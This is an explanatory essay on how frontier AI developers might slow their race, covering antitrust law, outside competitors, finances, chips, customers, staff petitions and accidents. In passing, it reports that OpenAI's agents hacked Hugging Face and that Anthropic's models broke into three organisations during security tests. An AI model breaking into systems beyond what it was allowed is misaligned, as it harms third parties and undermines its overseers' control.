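A windfall clause also has to stay in force until the company earns the profits it covers. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. A windfall clause would need to give a beneficiary outside the company the right to sue, because otherwise the company could cancel the clause when it became expensive.

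OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. Keeping the promise would end the race at its most dangerous stage and give the leader time to work on safety.

But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all within a few months of each other, it isn't clear who should help whom. The promise works best if every developer makes it. If only OpenAI does, it could even encourage rivals to hurry, since the first to get close would gain OpenAI's help as well as the lead.

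### How competition law treats a joint slowdown

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as those to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Anyone who suffers a loss from an illegal agreement can sue for three times their loss.

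Companies that agree to develop technology more slowly risk breaking competition law. In 1969, the US government sued the main American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty specifically prohibits agreements that limit "technical development".

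Unlike those companies, which held back technology that would have protected people, AI developers would be holding back technology they consider dangerous. That may not be a sufficient defence in America. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who defended an agreement by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument to the engineers'.

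A better defence would be that the agreement improves competition. Customers can't judge for themselves whether a model might escape its developer's control. A shared limit backed by tests could reassure them and bring more of them into the market, and a court using the rule of reason could count that as a benefit. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the agreement improves competition, and about whether a temporary limit that depends on safety evidence is close enough to an output cartel for a court to condemn it automatically.

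Cooperating on safety carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on the pace of AI development. Companies can usually share safety research, warn each other about incidents and develop testing standards through an open process, as long as they don't discuss prices, customers or release plans. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures and standards work by the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the actual loss if participants notify the government. For standards work, though, that protection covers the organisation that develops the standards, not the companies taking part.

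Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's warning that the regular meetings under the White House Accord may raise competition concerns, but notes that the companies' commitments cover safety controls and not speed. Gan suggests that the law should treat standards for pacing research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

This distinction largely reconciles what Amodei and Altman have said. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination most useful for pacing was "legally challenging" and needed government support.

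Trump's approval of an agreement doesn't make it legal. The Supreme Court held in 1940, in a case about oil companies, that officials' informal approval gives no immunity from competition law. But companies can legally lobby together for a law that slows them all down. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against competition claims. The government used the Act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic, but using it to slow AI development would be much more ambitious.

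Developers could avoid a formal agreement by each adopting the same limit separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. Independent decisions are legal even when they match, but a company that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do may give a court evidence of an agreement. Companies also can't enforce each other's separate promises. Monitoring and punishment would make a slowdown more reliable, but they could also make it harder to defend in court because price-fixing cartels rely on them too.

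### Would outsiders catch up?

Critics of a joint slowdown argue that companies outside the accord would overtake its members. The accord includes no Chinese developer, and the best open-weight models are only four to six months behind the best closed ones. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the international cooperation a slowdown requires is "highly unrealistic" at present.

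An agreement to slow AI development could let members speed up again before an outsider caught up. If members with an 8-point lead on Epoch's index halved their pace until the lead shrank to 4 points, they would get about seven months of slower progress and still be ahead. Safety methods published during that time could help outsiders too.

Seven months may be enough to improve security or finish an important set of tests. But people such as Lifland think making AI safe will take many years. A slowdown that long would require China to take part.

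Amodei thinks some agreement with China is possible and describes several levels, from easiest to hardest. The countries could ban narrow uses such as making biological weapons, then require tests before release, then set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and finally agree to a full pause. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent, and argues that a country loses little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". The comparison depends on each side being able to check the other's progress, which is harder with AI because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos.

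### Would a slowdown protect the leaders' profits?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies in one country would write the rules for everyone. He also opposes any waiver from competition law, saying that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't set the rules for such an important technology.

The leaders would have a lot to gain. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026. Halving that would have saved it nearly $5 billion, and if its rivals had done the same, it would have lost few customers. In Gan's model, the three developers are together worth about 3.3 times as much under the common rule as when they race. All of that gain comes from avoiding a disaster, which would benefit the public too. But the model doesn't include prices, so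 it can't show whether customers would pay more.

AI shares fell in the days after Amodei and other leaders called for a slowdown in September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. If a slowdown were mainly a way to protect profits, shares in the protected companies should have risen. But the fall doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI and Anthropic weren't yet listed, and the companies that sell them chips would lose from a slowdown even if the developers gained.

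The two objections partly conflict. If outsiders can catch up within months, customers will soon have a cheap alternative, and a slowdown won't protect the leaders' profits for long. The leaders would do best if the agreement also held outsiders back, for example through safety standards that only the richest companies could afford to meet. Companies in other industries have abused standards this way. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipes that protect electrical wiring, packed a standards meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1988.

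Smaller developers and customers could guard against this if they had a vote on the standards. The leading developers could make their motives more believable by promising to put the money they save into safety research. The White House Accord does not require either the vote or the promise.

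## Money, chips, customers and staff as limits on speed

Developers could also slow down without an agreement if they ran short of money or chips, or if customers or staff turned against them.

### Falling prices and rising costs

A frontier developer has to spend more on each new model while the price it can charge for older capabilities falls steeply. If revenue and investment don't cover the cost, it has to train smaller models or train new ones less often.

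Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by 144% in the second, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Price cuts on new models and discounts for large customers reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by 52%.

Computing costs did more damage. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second, according to Sacra. Those ratios imply that the spending rose by about 77%, from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion. About half of the third-quarter spending, $5.0 billion, was for computing power under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than the same power under multi-year contracts.

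Anthropic could afford it. Its operating margin was 15%, excluding pay in shares and a charge for matching employees' donations, and Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit before its record share sale. But Rijo notes that its $895 billion of spending commitments run for roughly two decades. That averages $45 billion a year, or about two thirds of its current annual revenue. With fixed bills that large, Anthropic can slow its research but can't easily stop selling.

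OpenAI is under more strain. According to press reports collected in Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*, it made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, including share-based pay, and may use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but later cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By early November it had raised about $11 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. That would cover about three months of cash use at the projected 2026 rate.

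OpenAI isn't about to run out of money, since investors committed $122 billion in March and now value the company almost 50% more highly than they did then. Even a shortage of money might not slow it down. It has told investors that it expects revenue to triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, which seems hard to do without releasing better models quickly.

Financial pressure may reduce the number of competitors more than it slows the leaders. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler observes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. But both companies own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are still helping to pay for the race.

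A general loss of confidence among investors would slow all AI developers. AI shares fell sharply at the end of October as investors questioned whether data centres would earn enough, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). But on November 19, with American share indexes at seven-month lows, Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the offer price, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Investors had become choosier, which hurts weak developers much more than strong ones.

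### Does a stock-market listing encourage caution?

A company preparing to sell shares wants to show fast growth. In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027, which leaves several more months when a delayed model could hurt its case to investors.

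A stock market listing also forces a company to be more open about its risks, because shareholders can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's prospectus contained 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They included a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). On November 2, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and eight days later it announced that it had. But warnings don't slow research, and a long list of them partly protects the company from lawsuits.

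Anthropic's new shareholders can't use their votes to make the company move faster, because Anthropic gave its founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board. Shareholders can still sell, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

The timing of Anthropic's decisions suggests that preparing for a listing discourages restraint. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus played down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and he reads it as ruling out Anthropic slowing down on its own. Eleven days after listing, Anthropic announced its six-week delay. But this is only one case, and OpenAI paused training while preparing its own listing. An upcoming listing probably makes a company more eager to release models on time and also more afraid of an embarrassing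 accident.

### Chips and electricity

The supply of chips limits even rich developers. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Capacity for running AI agents has grown faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Epoch expects that growth to slow too.

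Gan's model of three developers assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If it doubled every nine months, a tenfold increase would take 30 months rather than 20. A single developer's computing power could still grow faster than the industry's if that developer took a larger share of the chips.

Electricity may hold the industry back further. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency says slow grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (which joins processors and memory into a working unit) are limiting growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, so developers won't build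 all of them.

These shortages limit how fast the industry can grow, but they don't give developers a reason to stop competing for a share of the existing supply. Suppose developers A and B each have 50 units of computing power. If a factory makes 10 more units and A buys them, A leads 60 to 50. If there are no new chips and A outbids B for 10 units that B was renting, A leads 60 to 40. The second deal gives A twice the lead, so A should be willing to pay more for it.

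A shortage of computing power most hurts developers without long contracts, plenty of cash or their own chips. Anthropic's $5.0 billion bill for short-term computing power suggests that a rich developer responds to scarcity by paying more, at least for a while. A shortage is therefore a poor substitute for a rule limiting the speed of all developers, under which no company could gain by outbidding another.

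### Customers, insurers and courts

Customers could punish a developer for an accident by buying from someone else. OpenAI's overall sales figures show little sign that they did so after July 2026, when the company disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. According to Radar Digital, OpenAI said its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% that quarter and its annualised revenue from business customers doubled.

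Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. Its growth slowed, but Mowshowitz blames unpopular models, problems with data retention and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, Anthropic was losing ground partly to OpenAI, whose own agents had hacked Hugging Face. But overall sales can't show how much either company would have sold without the incidents, and large customers may take months to change supplier.

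Large customers have the power to demand that their contracts include safety tests. About 11,900 of them provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September, according to Sacra, and Rijo reports that about 250 spent more than $10 million each. But Anthropic's net retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, so they don't seem to have been trying to leave.

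Insurers and courts can make a developer pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. An insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it, and a court can award damages to the victims. Either would slow a developer only if being careful saved it more money than the lost time was worth.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. It should expect to pay an average of $100 million a year in premiums or damages. If careful development halves the risk, the developer saves $50 million. But if it earns an extra $1 billion for each month it stays ahead, it makes $50 million in a day and a half, so it wouldn't accept a two-day delay to reduce the risk.

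The savings would be larger for a worse disaster, but the company might be unable to pay for one, and insurers cover losses only up to a limit. Legal and insurance costs are therefore more likely to prevent ordinary accidents than to slow the race towards much more powerful AI. They would also hurt small developers most. A $500 million judgment could bankrupt a start-up, but OpenAI lost that much every three or four days in the third quarter.

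Some victims may also prefer not to sue. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but NVIDIA, which is buying Hugging Face, supplies chips to OpenAI and so has reason to stay on good terms with it.

### What staff have asked for

AI researchers are scarce, so they could slow a developer by refusing to do some of its work. So far, their largest collective effort has been *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition to the US government that employees of several AI companies published on July 28, 2026. A copy of the list made that day shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on August 2. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Others worked at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral, according to Le360's *More than 1,200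 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026).

The signatories wanted the American government to help prepare tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They acknowledged that intense competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone. Some went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown (凤凰网, 2026, *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”*).

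The petition put little pressure on employers. Some signatories run the companies concerned, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The petition may be more useful as information for rivals, because each company could now see that senior people at its competitors wanted the means to slow down. That could build the trust needed in a stag hunt. However, the signatories gave up little by signing, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they want.

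Resigning is a stronger protest, but it can intensify the race. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders came from OpenAI, as did Sutskever, who started Safe Superintelligence. Their departures took talent from OpenAI and gave it new competitors. A researcher who joins a rival slows one company and speeds up another, so resignations reduce the overall pace only if people leave frontier research or move to safety work.

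Competition for recruits has a better record of changing how companies behave, if Amodei's account is right, but it has mostly spread practices that require little sacrifice.

Staff may also lose influence as AI improves. If researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, as Cotra guesses they do at Anthropic, losing one is an especially large setback. But once AI can do the research alone, a company could carry on without the researchers.

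### After an accident

An accident can slow a developer that has to repair the damage, and it can slow other developers by convincing them that the danger is greater than they thought. The summer of 2026 provides some evidence of both effects.

In August, Siegler compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, and OpenAI had paused some development. Siegler also mentions less flattering explanations. The companies might have wanted to keep newcomers out or cut spending before going public, or they might have been short of computing power. By its own figures, OpenAI moved most of the computing power it took from its Astra models to other models, which is evidence against the idea that it was saving money.

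The caution didn't last long, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after it disclosed the break-in. The break-in had a greater effect on what people said. The petition appeared one week after the disclosure, and Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September.

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model helps explain why opinions could change much more than behaviour, with many people calling for a slowdown but companies barely slowing. An accident that frightens everyone a little may only move companies into the model's middle region, where they would all rather pace but can still end up racing.

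A worse accident might push every company past that region, but companies could learn the opposite lesson from a minor one. OpenAI's sales kept growing after the break-in, and Google released four models that autumn despite OpenAI's second pause in training.
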